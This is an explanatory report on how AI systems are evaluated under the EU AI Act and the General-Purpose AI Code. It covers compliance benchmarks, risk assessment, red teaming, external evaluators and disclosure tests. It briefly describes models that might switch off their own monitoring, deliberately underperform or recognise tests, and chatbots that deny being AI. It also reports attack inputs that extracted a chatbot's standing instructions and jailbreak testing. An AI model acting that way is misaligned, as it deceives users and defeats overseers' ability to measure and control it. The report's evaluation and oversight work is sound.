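| Disclosure of AI presence | 0.36 (Yi-34B) | 1.00 (three models) |
| Fairness | 0.37 (Qwen1.5-72B) | 0.63 (Llama 2-70B) |
| Harmful content and toxicity | 0.96 (two models) | 0.99 (Claude 3 Opus) |

Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring highest. They are simple averages because the team found no ranking of the requirements in the Act. Averaging hides failures such as GPT-4 Turbo's zero for traceability, which the team took to mean a built-in watermark in the model's text. The model still scored 0.71 for transparency because the other three scores in that average were 0.89, 0.98 and 0.97. A company cannot make up for breaking one legal duty by doing well on another, so an average is a poor summary of compliance.

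The zero depends on a questionable reading of the law. Every model scored zero because none had a built-in watermark, but the marking duty in Article 50(2) falls on the provider of the system, who may be able to add the mark outside the model. The team's "corrigibility" requirement has an even weaker basis. It comes from Article 7, which lists factors for deciding whether to add new uses to the high-risk list. One factor is how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, but Article 7 does not require providers to make their models corrigible.

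Guldimann and colleagues had no usable measurement for many of the requirements they mapped. They found no suitable benchmark for corrigibility or explainability, and they could not assess training data that companies had not released. Their privacy benchmark gave every model a perfect score because it failed to detect memorised personal data in any of them. The copyright scores were also nearly perfect, but the test looked only for memorised text from a selection of popular books.

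The tests also had no pass mark. The team wrote that it could not convert scores into verdicts on compliance until concrete standards existed. It did conclude that no model it examined fully complied, mainly because developers had disclosed too little about their training data and methods, which a reader can establish from the documentation without running a benchmark. When INSAIT (2024) announced the release, a Commission spokesperson welcomed it as a "first step" in translating the Act, but this gave the scores no legal standing.

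ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt the suite on Inspect and replaced benchmarks that had become too easy or had leaked into training data. According to the project's software page, *COMPL-AI*, old and new scores are not comparable, even for benchmarks with the same name. The page lists 27 benchmarks, of which nine measure general capabilities and two measure resistance to attack. None of the 27 covers copyright, privacy or the marking of AI-generated text. The developers also plan to cover the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code.

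### Breaking down the high-risk requirements

Benchmarks are suitable for testing only some of the Act's duties. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) started from the rules for high-risk systems and asked what an assessor could check, with or without running the system. They grouped the duties under 11 requirements, divided these into 48 sub-requirements and assigned 66 verification activities to them. They used technical standards, audit manuals, data protection law and research papers to fill gaps in the Act.

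Each activity is either a test, which measures how something behaves, or a control, which checks that a process, safeguard or document exists. The mapping also labels each activity by its target: the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. The other 53 are controls, such as confirming that a human can override the system or that somebody has assigned responsibility for each task.

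For red teaming, one of the 13 tests, the assessor must examine "whether adversarial testing is conducted to uncover vulnerabilities". A provider could satisfy that wording with one afternoon of testing and poor results, because the mapping includes no metric or threshold. The mapping is useful for finding missing evidence, but an assessor still has to decide what counts as good evidence.

Some activities also go further than the Act. Under human oversight, the mapping includes obtaining users' informed consent and letting them switch AI functions off. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system, but it does not require consent. Buscemi and colleagues present their breakdown as one possible interpretation, so failing one of its checks does not necessarily mean breaking the law.

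They illustrated the method with an AI system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles, which they are studying with the truck maker Scania. Under the red-teaming entry, they report that testers attacked the system with synthetic inputs, including manipulated timing messages, but they give no success rate. Several other entries describe what the company should do rather than what it has done, so the case shows how an assessor might fill in the map, but not whether the system complies. The detector is not generative AI, so an assessor would need different tests for a chatbot.

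### Governance-as-Code, checks with their assumptions attached

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns the Act's requirements into checks that software can run. Its 43 pass-or-fail criteria, grouped into six modules, cover the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the marking duty in Article 50. Some checks run before deployment, some are used to decide whether a new version may go live, and others monitor the system in use. The framework stores each result as evidence under the relevant article, along with any threshold or assumption behind it.

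For robustness, where Article 15 requires "appropriate levels", they propose this formula:

minimum pass rate = the larger of (floor) and (baseline − tolerated drop)

The baseline is the pass rate that the provider claims in its technical documentation. The provider also chooses the tolerated drop, while the floor should come from a published benchmark or, once available, a harmonised standard. With a baseline of 97%, a tolerated drop of two percentage points and a floor of 90%, the system must pass at least 95% of attempts. If the provider had claimed only 91%, the minimum would be 90%. A provider can therefore make the test easier by claiming a lower pass rate. Only the floor limits this effect, and nobody has yet agreed on what it should be.

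To test for bias, Paul and Nandy chose eight measurable features of a reply, including how strongly it recommends something and how often it hedges. The suite sends the same request while varying the customer's apparent age, income, region or gender. The system passes if no feature differs by a statistically significant amount. A company that sends fewer requests is therefore more likely to pass, because a smaller test is less likely to detect a real difference. An auditor should ask how small a difference the test could have detected.

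They tested the framework on two commercial systems and compared the results with manual audits. The first was an advisory chatbot that counted as high-risk because it helped assess creditworthiness. The checks found the same eight problems as the manual audit. Of 200 attack inputs, 23% extracted the chatbot's standing instructions and 8% obtained advice it was not supposed to give. Both results failed the declared threshold, but the paper does not report the threshold, floor or baseline. This is a serious omission because the method's main claimed advantage is that it makes such numbers visible.

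Another check found a rise in invented content that a one-off audit could miss. The company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing it, and over six weeks the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, even though the model's weights had not changed.

The automated review of the chatbot took 18 hours of work, including 14 hours of human review of the flagged failures, while the manual audit took 72 hours. The saving is plausible, but Paul and Nandy do not report how many flags were false alarms, or whether the people who wrote the checks already knew the manual audit's findings. Two systems are also too few to show how the method would perform elsewhere.

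The second system generated marketing text. The checks again matched the manual audit, with four findings. One was that the text carried no machine-readable mark. The other three cite Articles 10, 11 and 15, which apply only to high-risk systems, but the paper classifies this system as limited-risk. Those three findings may point to real weaknesses, such as a filter that let through 34% of subtly misleading claims, but they are not breaches of the articles cited. Better testing could not have fixed this error, because it lies in the choice of articles.

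The paper's introduction also gives the pre-Omnibus date of 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk rules. Two of the three violations it describes as triggering penalties concern high-risk duties that do not yet apply. A wrong date in a rule file will produce false findings just as reliably as a wrong threshold.

### Who may set the threshold?

A harmonised standard or a common specification could set a pass mark for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and a court could rule that a particular result was inadequate. If there is no pass mark, the provider sets its own limit, as Article 9 expects for high-risk systems.

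One argument for letting providers set their own limits is that a legal limit of 1% on successful attacks would be strict if the test gave a skilled attacker 50 tries, but lenient if it used a list of old jailbreaks that every developer has already blocked. Specifying a test suite in the law would avoid this problem, but companies could then train their models to pass it. Providers also know their safeguards and customers better than a regulator does, and can change a limit as attacks improve. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary favourable to the Code, argues that the Code gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt measurably safer practices.

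The company choosing the limit has a conflict of interest because it earns money if the model passes. It can pick a weak attacker or a generous tolerance, or move the limit after seeing the score. Even honest companies will make different choices, so two models could both be called "sufficiently robust" when one is fifty times easier to jailbreak than the other. Buscemi and colleagues regard such differences between organisations and countries as a central risk in implementing the Act. Petar Tsankov of LatticeFlow AI, quoted in Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?*, argues that the Act's success depends largely on developing "concrete, precise technical requirements" and benchmarks.

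Leaving the decision to independent outsiders removes the commercial interest, but they still have to make the same choices. *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance with…*, published in May 2026 by the developers of a test called Aithos LARA, reports average legal compliance of between 7% and 54% for 12 models run through 10 scenarios. What counts as "acceptable" is the developers' own judgement. The percentages also describe how models behaved in invented situations, whereas the Act's duties fall on the companies and people who supply or use the models.

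The Code makes it harder for a provider to move its limit unnoticed. A signatory must set out its risk tiers in a written framework, finalise it at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must also record any later change, with reasons, in a change log. But the framework need not contain an attack success rate, and the provider may have run many of its tests before finalising it. A provider-set limit is therefore most credible when a dated record shows that the provider fixed the limit, the attacker, the number of tries and the judge before the test. The AI Office could also make results easier to compare by publishing guidance on the attacker, the number of tries and the judge, without choosing a pass mark.

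## What testing must providers of the most capable models carry out?

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of this evaluation, providers must conduct and document adversarial testing. Article 55(1)(b) adds a wider duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources. Neither provision specifies which tests to run, how long they should take or who should carry them out.

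For companies that have signed the General-Purpose AI Code, its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.) sets out a process that runs from listing risks to deciding whether to release the model, with an appendix of standards for the tests. Suppose the Paris company has signed the Code and just trained a model above the compute threshold for systemic risk.

The chapter requires evaluation methods that are at least "state of the art", which its glossary defines as the forefront of research that goes beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at the time, so a public red-team suite that most developers already run is probably best practice at most. However, a recital allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out a risk. If a model cannot solve beginners' hacking exercises even with good tools and many attempts, its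 provider does not need months of expert testing to conclude that the model can't attack a power grid.

The Act's demand for "standardised" protocols is harder to meet, because methods at the forefront of research are usually too new to have been standardised. But in July 2026, an international network of government evaluation bodies completed its first document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's members include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. Following the document does not create a presumption of conformity, but an auditor can use it to check whether a provider's methods are consistent with those of other evaluators.

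### From a list of risks to a decision

The provider first compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, threats to democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. The provider then decides which risks on its list are systemic. Every signatory must treat the four "specified" risks in the table as systemic and assess them. The tests in the last column are examples, not requirements.

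| Specified risk | What the provider must look for | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help that makes such weapons much easier to obtain or use, or much more harmful | Compare how well beginners plan laboratory work with and without the model |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Give the model a simulated task in which it could switch off its own monitoring |
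| Cyber offence | Help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure | Let the model attack a replica of a company's network |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Have the model plan and run an influence campaign in a simulation |

Next, the provider writes scenarios for each risk. In one scenario for the Paris company, a criminal group with moderate programming skills might use the model to find a flaw in a grid operator's software and write a working attack. Testers use the scenario to decide which skills to imitate, which tools to give the model and what kind of help from the model would matter. Under the Code, the provider chooses the number of scenarios and their level of detail, as long as both are "appropriate".

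The analysis draws on evaluations of the model and on information that does not depend on the model, such as incident databases, research literature and interviews with experts. The evaluation methods the Code lists include red teaming, question sets, benchmarks, human uplift studies, simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a particular flaw so that they can study it. The evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of what the model can do.

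The provider then models the risk, which means describing the steps by which the model could lead to harm, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a range of percentages and sums in euros. With numbers, the Paris company's estimate for its grid scenario might look like this:

extra successful attacks per year = capable attackers per year × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the model's help is decisive

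If there are 20 such attackers, each has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, and the help turns a failed attack into a successful one in 10% of cases, the expected result is 20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.1 extra successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. If each successful attack causes €50 million to €500 million in damage, the expected damage is €5 million to €50 million a year. An automated red-team suite can help estimate only the 5%. The number of attackers has to come from information about crime, and the 10% from uplift studies or expert judgement. If all three figures were three times too low, the true risk would be 27 times as high.

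Finally, the provider compares the risk with the tiers in its written framework, which must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates advanced models, gives a measurable example. A model reaches the template's cyber tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR stresses that the Code does not prescribe this tier.

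Suppose the Paris company uses the same tier and its model manages six-hour challenges. Whether that is low enough depends on the safety margin, which must also allow for possible improvements after the test. Another factor the Code mentions is the accuracy of similar past assessments. Better tools could plausibly raise the model from six-hour to eight-hour challenges soon after release, so a cautious company would already apply the safeguards it had planned for the higher tier.

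If the provider cannot accept the risk, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, strengthen the safeguards and repeat the process before going ahead. It must also repeat the assessment when it has reason to believe its earlier justification no longer holds. If the reason is a deliberate change, such as giving the model new tools, the provider must do the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the provider must update the assessment at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

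### What counts as a rigorous evaluation

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets standards for the evaluations in a full assessment. They must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test setting. The glossary mentions large enough samples, statistical power, and keeping test questions out of the training data. Power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference. Suppose the company's old model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks and its new one solves 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the company needs about 290 independent attempts by each model. With 50 attempts each, it would miss the increase about four times in five.

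External validity means that the test result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A replica network without defenders could make a model look more dangerous than it is, while a short time limit could make it look less dangerous. The provider can document differences between the test and real conditions, and test in several environments.

An evaluation is reproducible if others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The provider can support this by giving the AI Office the test data, the code and a description of the environment. Unlike a screenshot of the final score, a log that records every setting and reply, such as Inspect's, helps others reproduce the evaluation.

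Elicitation must match both the skill of the misuse actors in the scenarios and the way customers are likely to use the model. If the Paris company plans to sell the model as a coding agent that can run programs, testing it in a plain chat window is not enough. The Code's examples of elicitation include giving the model more computing time per answer, better tools, carefully written prompts, further training and "scaffolding", which is software that helps a model carry out a task in many steps. The methods should also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms in the test.

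Safeguards need separate tests. Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to examine whether they work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The more the decision to release the model depends on a safeguard, the more thorough these tests must be. For example, a filter needs extensive testing if it is the only thing that prevents the model from helping a beginner make a biological weapon, whereas a weak filter may not matter much if the model has no dangerous knowledge.

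Capability tests and safeguard tests therefore need different versions of the same model. To measure capabilities, testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. This is often a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones. To measure safeguards, they need the model with its refusals and filters switched on.

The appendix also covers the people and resources behind the tests. A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a group of jailbreak experts without a biologist is not qualified to assess biological weapons risk. The Code's examples of a suitable background are a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a recognised evaluation method, and three years of work in a relevant field. Teams need enough computing power and engineers who can fix software errors that make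 the model look less capable than it is. Where appropriate, teams also need access to the model's internal workings and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

The testing team must also have enough time. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, though this is not a fixed minimum. That time covers designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. An automated scan that finishes overnight can be part of this work, but an auditor should ask what else the team did.

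### When outsiders must test the model

Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the provider's own team. They need expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and good information security. They must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider. The provider must give them adequate access, information and time, and it may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

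One of the two exemptions applies if the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It can then go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. An auditor should check when the search began, because a call published shortly before a planned release would hardly count as early.

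The other exemption applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must be a model whose risks the provider has already assessed in full and reported to the AI Office, or one that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. The provider must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must also create no materially different risk scenario and have no known feature that materially raises the risk. This exemption suits smaller or older models. A company's most capable new model will rarely qualify, because it is usually built to score higher.

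The AI Office is working on how to judge evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, it met experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 to discuss a scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence. Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. Financial independence matters because an evaluator that earns most of its income from one AI company may find it hard to publish bad news about that company.

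Outside testing continues after release. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The similarly-safe exemption also applies. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

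### Where an automated suite fits

Automated suites fit most clearly under the Code's Measure 1.2, which requires "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life. The provider chooses the trigger points for these evaluations and justifies them in its framework. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, the number of people with access, or new tools. The Paris company might run its suite once a month, each time it doubles the compute used for training, and before it connects the model to the internet. If the scores rise unexpectedly, it has to consider broader tests or a full assessment.

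These lighter evaluations do not have to meet the standards of Appendix 3, so an auditor should not fault a monthly scan for having no outside participants. For the same reason, the provider cannot present a series of monthly scans as the full assessment.

| Task under the Code | What a fixed automated suite can contribute | What the provider still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lighter evaluation at a trigger point | Possibly the whole test | Sensible trigger points and a plan for unexpected results |
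| Comparison with a safe reference model | Benchmark scores, if the tests are good enough | A check for new scenarios and relevant differences |
| Capability evaluation | Repeatable tasks with comparable scores | Strong elicitation and open-ended testing |
| Safeguard evaluation | Success rates for known attacks | New attacks, fine-tuning where relevant, and a view of likely changes |
| Risk estimate | One or two of the input figures | Information on attackers, uplift and damage |
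| External evaluation | Software that the evaluator can use | Independent, qualified people |

A full assessment needs both a fixed test suite and open-ended testing, because a provider that tests only for known problems will have no estimate for unknown ones.

### What signatories published in 2026

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a summary of its framework under the Code that also covers a Californian law on advanced models. Before release, the company runs "scalable evaluations" that indicate whether a model may have reached a new risk tier. It then considers expert red teaming, expert advice and more expensive outside tests. It treats a single capability measurement as a lower bound, and has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is close to the Code's approach, in which automated tests are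 one input to a broader judgement.

The tiers are hard to measure. To reach the highest cyber tier, a model might have to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Testers can't attack real critical systems, so they must use substitutes, and the strength of their conclusions depends on how closely these resemble real ones. METR's eight-hour tier is easier to test but is a weaker indicator of actual damage.

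OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation does not appear to meet the Code. Its framework calls the risk "exploratory", sets no tiers for it, and mentions estimating probability and severity only for the other three specified risks. The Code requires tiers and estimates for all four. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better against influence campaigns than evaluating the model beforehand. That may be true of some campaigns, but the Code requires signatories to do both. The unredacted framework sent to the AI Office may contain more, so an auditor would need to read it before concluding that the company has broken its commitment.

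Anthropic, another signatory, publishes long reports called system cards for its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted users. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. METR tested the model's ability to speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with the company's own.

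In the card, the company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It did so partly because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and no single test score produced the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its estimate on a chain of written claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the claims could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The Code permits such verbal estimates, which can include evidence that is hard to put into numbers, but even careful readers may disagree about which risks count as "low".

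Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in a simulated covert influence campaign, a helpful-only version of the model was more capable than the previous Opus model and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The test addresses at least part of the manipulation risk, which suggests that developers can learn something about that risk before release.

The same card reports that Opus 5.5, working as an agent without the safeguards the company adds in production, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. The product's safety therefore depends more on those safeguards, and under Appendix 3.3 they need correspondingly thorough tests. Anthropic writes that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and set a temporarily wider safety margin in its cyber safeguards. Readers can judge the claim about jailbreaks only if they know how thoroughly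 testers searched for them. For its tier on chemical and biological weapons, METR's template requires the developer to verify that "thousands of hours" of red teaming cannot find a universal jailbreak.

Independent comparisons with the Code are older. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, used Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 as a reference for outside testing at eight AI companies in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). In a companion table on elicitation, it compared the companies' published reports with Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described relevant methods. Google DeepMind, for example, gave its model 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud was "Not Mentioned".

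A missing description does not prove that a company skipped the work. Some of the models, including xAI's Grok 4 and Meta's Llama 4, were also on the market before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. The comparison is better evidence of how little outsiders could verify in late 2025 than of who was breaking the rules. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a 2025 review of documents from more than a dozen companies, also does not measure compliance, as its introduction expressly states, and it used the Code's third draft.

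### What providers must show if they did not sign

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are not on the list.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider that has not signed the Code can comply with Article 55 by other methods. It must show the Commission that these are adequate, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest doing so with a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) confirms that the Code informs how the Commission assesses alternative approaches. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI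 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) reports that the AI Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55.

A non-signatory could, for example, replace external evaluators with two internal teams that work separately and report to different managers. It would have to explain why the second team's findings are as trustworthy as an outsider's. Arguing that the Code is voluntary would not be enough, because the Act itself requires the provider to evaluate the model.

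Signing the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, although CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and AI Frontiers both wrote that it does. Under the Code's objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

### Objections from industry and civil society

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The rule on external evaluators gives this objection some support, because Article 55 does not mention them and recital 114 refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The AI Office considers external evaluators a key element of the duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Its position is reasonable for the most dangerous capabilities, where a provider's mistake could harm many people outside the company,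 but no court has confirmed it.

OpenAI supports the Code but asks, in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" and can adapt as technology changes. The Code already provides much of this. Its requirements increase with the risk, small companies can provide less detail, and providers of similarly safe models can skip some of the work.

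The Code's other critics also object mainly to that flexibility. GovAI, a research organisation, finds that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk make providers difficult to compare. For instance, OpenAI's middle tier for chemical and biological weapons measures how much a model helps beginners compared with the tools available in 2021. If another company uses today's search engines as its baseline, the same model could look less dangerous. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift, which would make results easier to compare while leaving companies free to choose their tests.

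GovAI also wants providers to pay more attention to trusted-access programmes, in which vetted customers get a version of a model with fewer restrictions. Mythos 5.1 is one such version. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for dangerous capabilities, but the risk also depends on how well the company checks its customers and protects their accounts. Red-teaming the model does not measure either.

CSET criticises the lack of public information. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive details. Some secrecy is reasonable because a precise description of a weak safeguard would help attackers, but this does not justify withholding how many attempts the testers made or how long they had.

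Some worry that companies choose their own limits, and CSET responds that companies must set them in advance. Companies can still change the limits later. Anthropic's August 2026 report, for example, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An auditor should compare the date of each change with the dates of the tests it affects.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the problem goes beyond thresholds. Companies also decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The criticism is only partly right about signatories, who must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment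 and justify their choice of methods if the AI Office asks. The public has no comparable right, and the AI Office can only ask about a decision if it knows to look for it.

Soon after the Code was published, Soder and Prović wrote in *From Code to Compliance* (2025) that its success will depend on political will and the institutional capacity to enforce it. Even outside evaluators may miss important evidence if they see only a finished model for a few weeks. Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 included a METR report, but in the review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz still disputed part of the company's assessment of autonomy risks.

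The AI Office is considering "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents over a longer period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces a January 2027 workshop on them. The open questions include who should grade the evaluators, how long they should stay, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings.

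## Which transparency duties can be tested?

Nearly all companies that sell generative AI products have transparency duties, even though most do not develop models with systemic risk and so fall outside Article 55. System providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) and mark synthetic output (Article 50(2)), while model providers must document their models (Article 53).

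An automated suite can test most of the disclosure duty. Testers can also measure marking, but they need a detector and a large collection of sample files instead of hostile prompts. A person has to read the documentation, although a probe can sometimes show that a statement in it is wrong.

The main guide to Article 50 is the set of guidelines in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their primary reference. The Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026, 13 days before Article 50 began to apply. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only from their formal adoption, which would follow once all language versions existed. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency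 obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, but gives no adoption date. The page was last updated on 5 November, which would fit a formal adoption around that time. Whether and when the guidelines were formally adopted matters little, because they are non-binding and the duties come from the Act.

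### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50(1) covers AI systems that people interact with directly. The guidelines describe interaction as a two-way exchange, so the rule covers the Munich company's travel chatbot but not a spam filter. If an employee uses AI to draft a reply, checks the draft and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee and does not need a notice. The duty still applies when an employee is only available to step in.

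The provider can choose the form of the notice. For most systems, one prominent notice before the first exchange is probably enough, but each new person must get it, and each new session should begin with it. The European Commission lists several notices that are insufficient on their own:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- a machine-readable mark that the user cannot see
- a vague word such as "assistant"
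- a general statement that services on the website use AI
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"

Suppose the travel agency presents the chatbot as "Lena, your travel assistant", next to a photograph of a smiling woman. That would fail, because "assistant" could mean a person or a program, and the photograph suggests a person. A label reading "Lena is an AI system" above the input field would probably pass.

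Some uses need reminders during the conversation that the user is talking to an AI. The guidelines mention systems that talk to children or people in distress, AI companions, and systems that give advice on money, law or health. Every system must also say that it is an AI when a user asks or seems confused about this.

No code of practice covers this duty. According to the European Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, providers decide for themselves which measures are adequate, taking the guidelines into account.

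### When the use of AI is obvious

A provider can leave out the notice if the use of AI would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. EU consumer law uses the same test for the average consumer. The provider has to consider who is likely to use the system, including people it was not meant for, and what an average member of that group would notice. If children or elderly people are likely users, the provider must expect less of that average person.

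The European Commission reads the exception as covering only cases where there is "almost no doubt left". Its examples include a code-review chatbot available only to professional developers, an internal assistant for trained staff, and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. It lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that do need a notice. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough, because people may still not recognise one.

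An attack success rate can't show whether something is obvious, because that depends on what people believe. A provider that wants to rely on the exception could run a small user study, though for most products showing the notice is easier. If 60 people from the expected audience used the chatbot without a notice and six of them thought a person had answered, it would be hard to argue that almost no doubt remained.

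### Agents that contact other people

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks somewhat independently, such as making bookings or buying things. If the Munich company lets its chatbot email hotels to change a reservation, the hotel clerk who reads the email is also dealing with an AI system, but hasn't visited the website or seen its label.

Under the guidelines, the agent must tell the clerk that it is an AI system and on whose behalf it is acting. The provider often cannot know in advance whether a person or a machine will receive a message. In that case, the provider should design and instruct the agent to identify itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely. For example, the email software can add the disclosure to every message, so that it does not depend on what the model writes. The agent should also identify itself to the customer at key steps, such as when it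 asks for authorisation to pay.

The guidelines' duty to name the person behind the agent goes further than Article 50(1), which only requires that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The duty makes sense, since a clerk needs to know whose booking to change. But if an agent discloses that it is AI without naming the customer, the auditor should record a departure from the guidelines, which is not necessarily a breach of the Act.

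### A small test of disclosure

The Munich company could test its chatbot with five checks.

| Check | What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Opens the chat on every channel and records the first screen, or the first seconds of a call | Plain words in the chat itself identify the system as AI |
| Timing | Starts as a new visitor, as a returning visitor and through a link that opens the chat directly | The notice appears no later than the first message, every time |
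| Accessibility | Repeats the start with a screen reader, with enlarged text and without a mouse | The user gets the same information |
| Direct question | Asks whether the system is human, in different words, languages and stages of the conversation | The reply makes clear that it is AI |
| Confusion | Writes as a customer who plainly believes that a person is answering | The reply corrects the mistake |

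The checks on notice, timing and accessibility concern the interface, which normally behaves the same way each time, so a few dozen trials after each software update may be enough if they cover every language and device. The company should also test the settings that its customers can change. If the travel agency can hide the label or give the chatbot a human name and face, a test of the default version is weak evidence of what travellers see.

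Providers have to follow the accessibility rules that already apply to their service, such as the European Accessibility Act, because Article 50 adds none of its own. Software can find a label that a screen reader would skip, but somebody who uses a screen reader is a better judge of whether the notice makes sense. If children are likely to use the system, they must be able to understand the notice too.

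The replies to questions vary, so those checks need many attempts. With 20 wordings, five languages and three points in the conversation, the company would run 300 conversations. Suppose three replies identify the system as a human customer service agent. The overall failure rate is 1%, but if all three failures occur late in Italian conversations, the rate for that group of 20 is 15%. The company should report results for each group because the overall rate would not show this difference.

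Even a low failure rate is probably unacceptable here. The guidelines require disclosure "in all situations" where somebody asks about the system's nature, and a denial is worse than silence because it actively misleads the customer. Testing cannot prove that a language model will never deny being AI. Even after 300 conversations without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The company can rely less on the model by adding a permanent on-screen label and a filter that recognises the question and returns a fixed answer.

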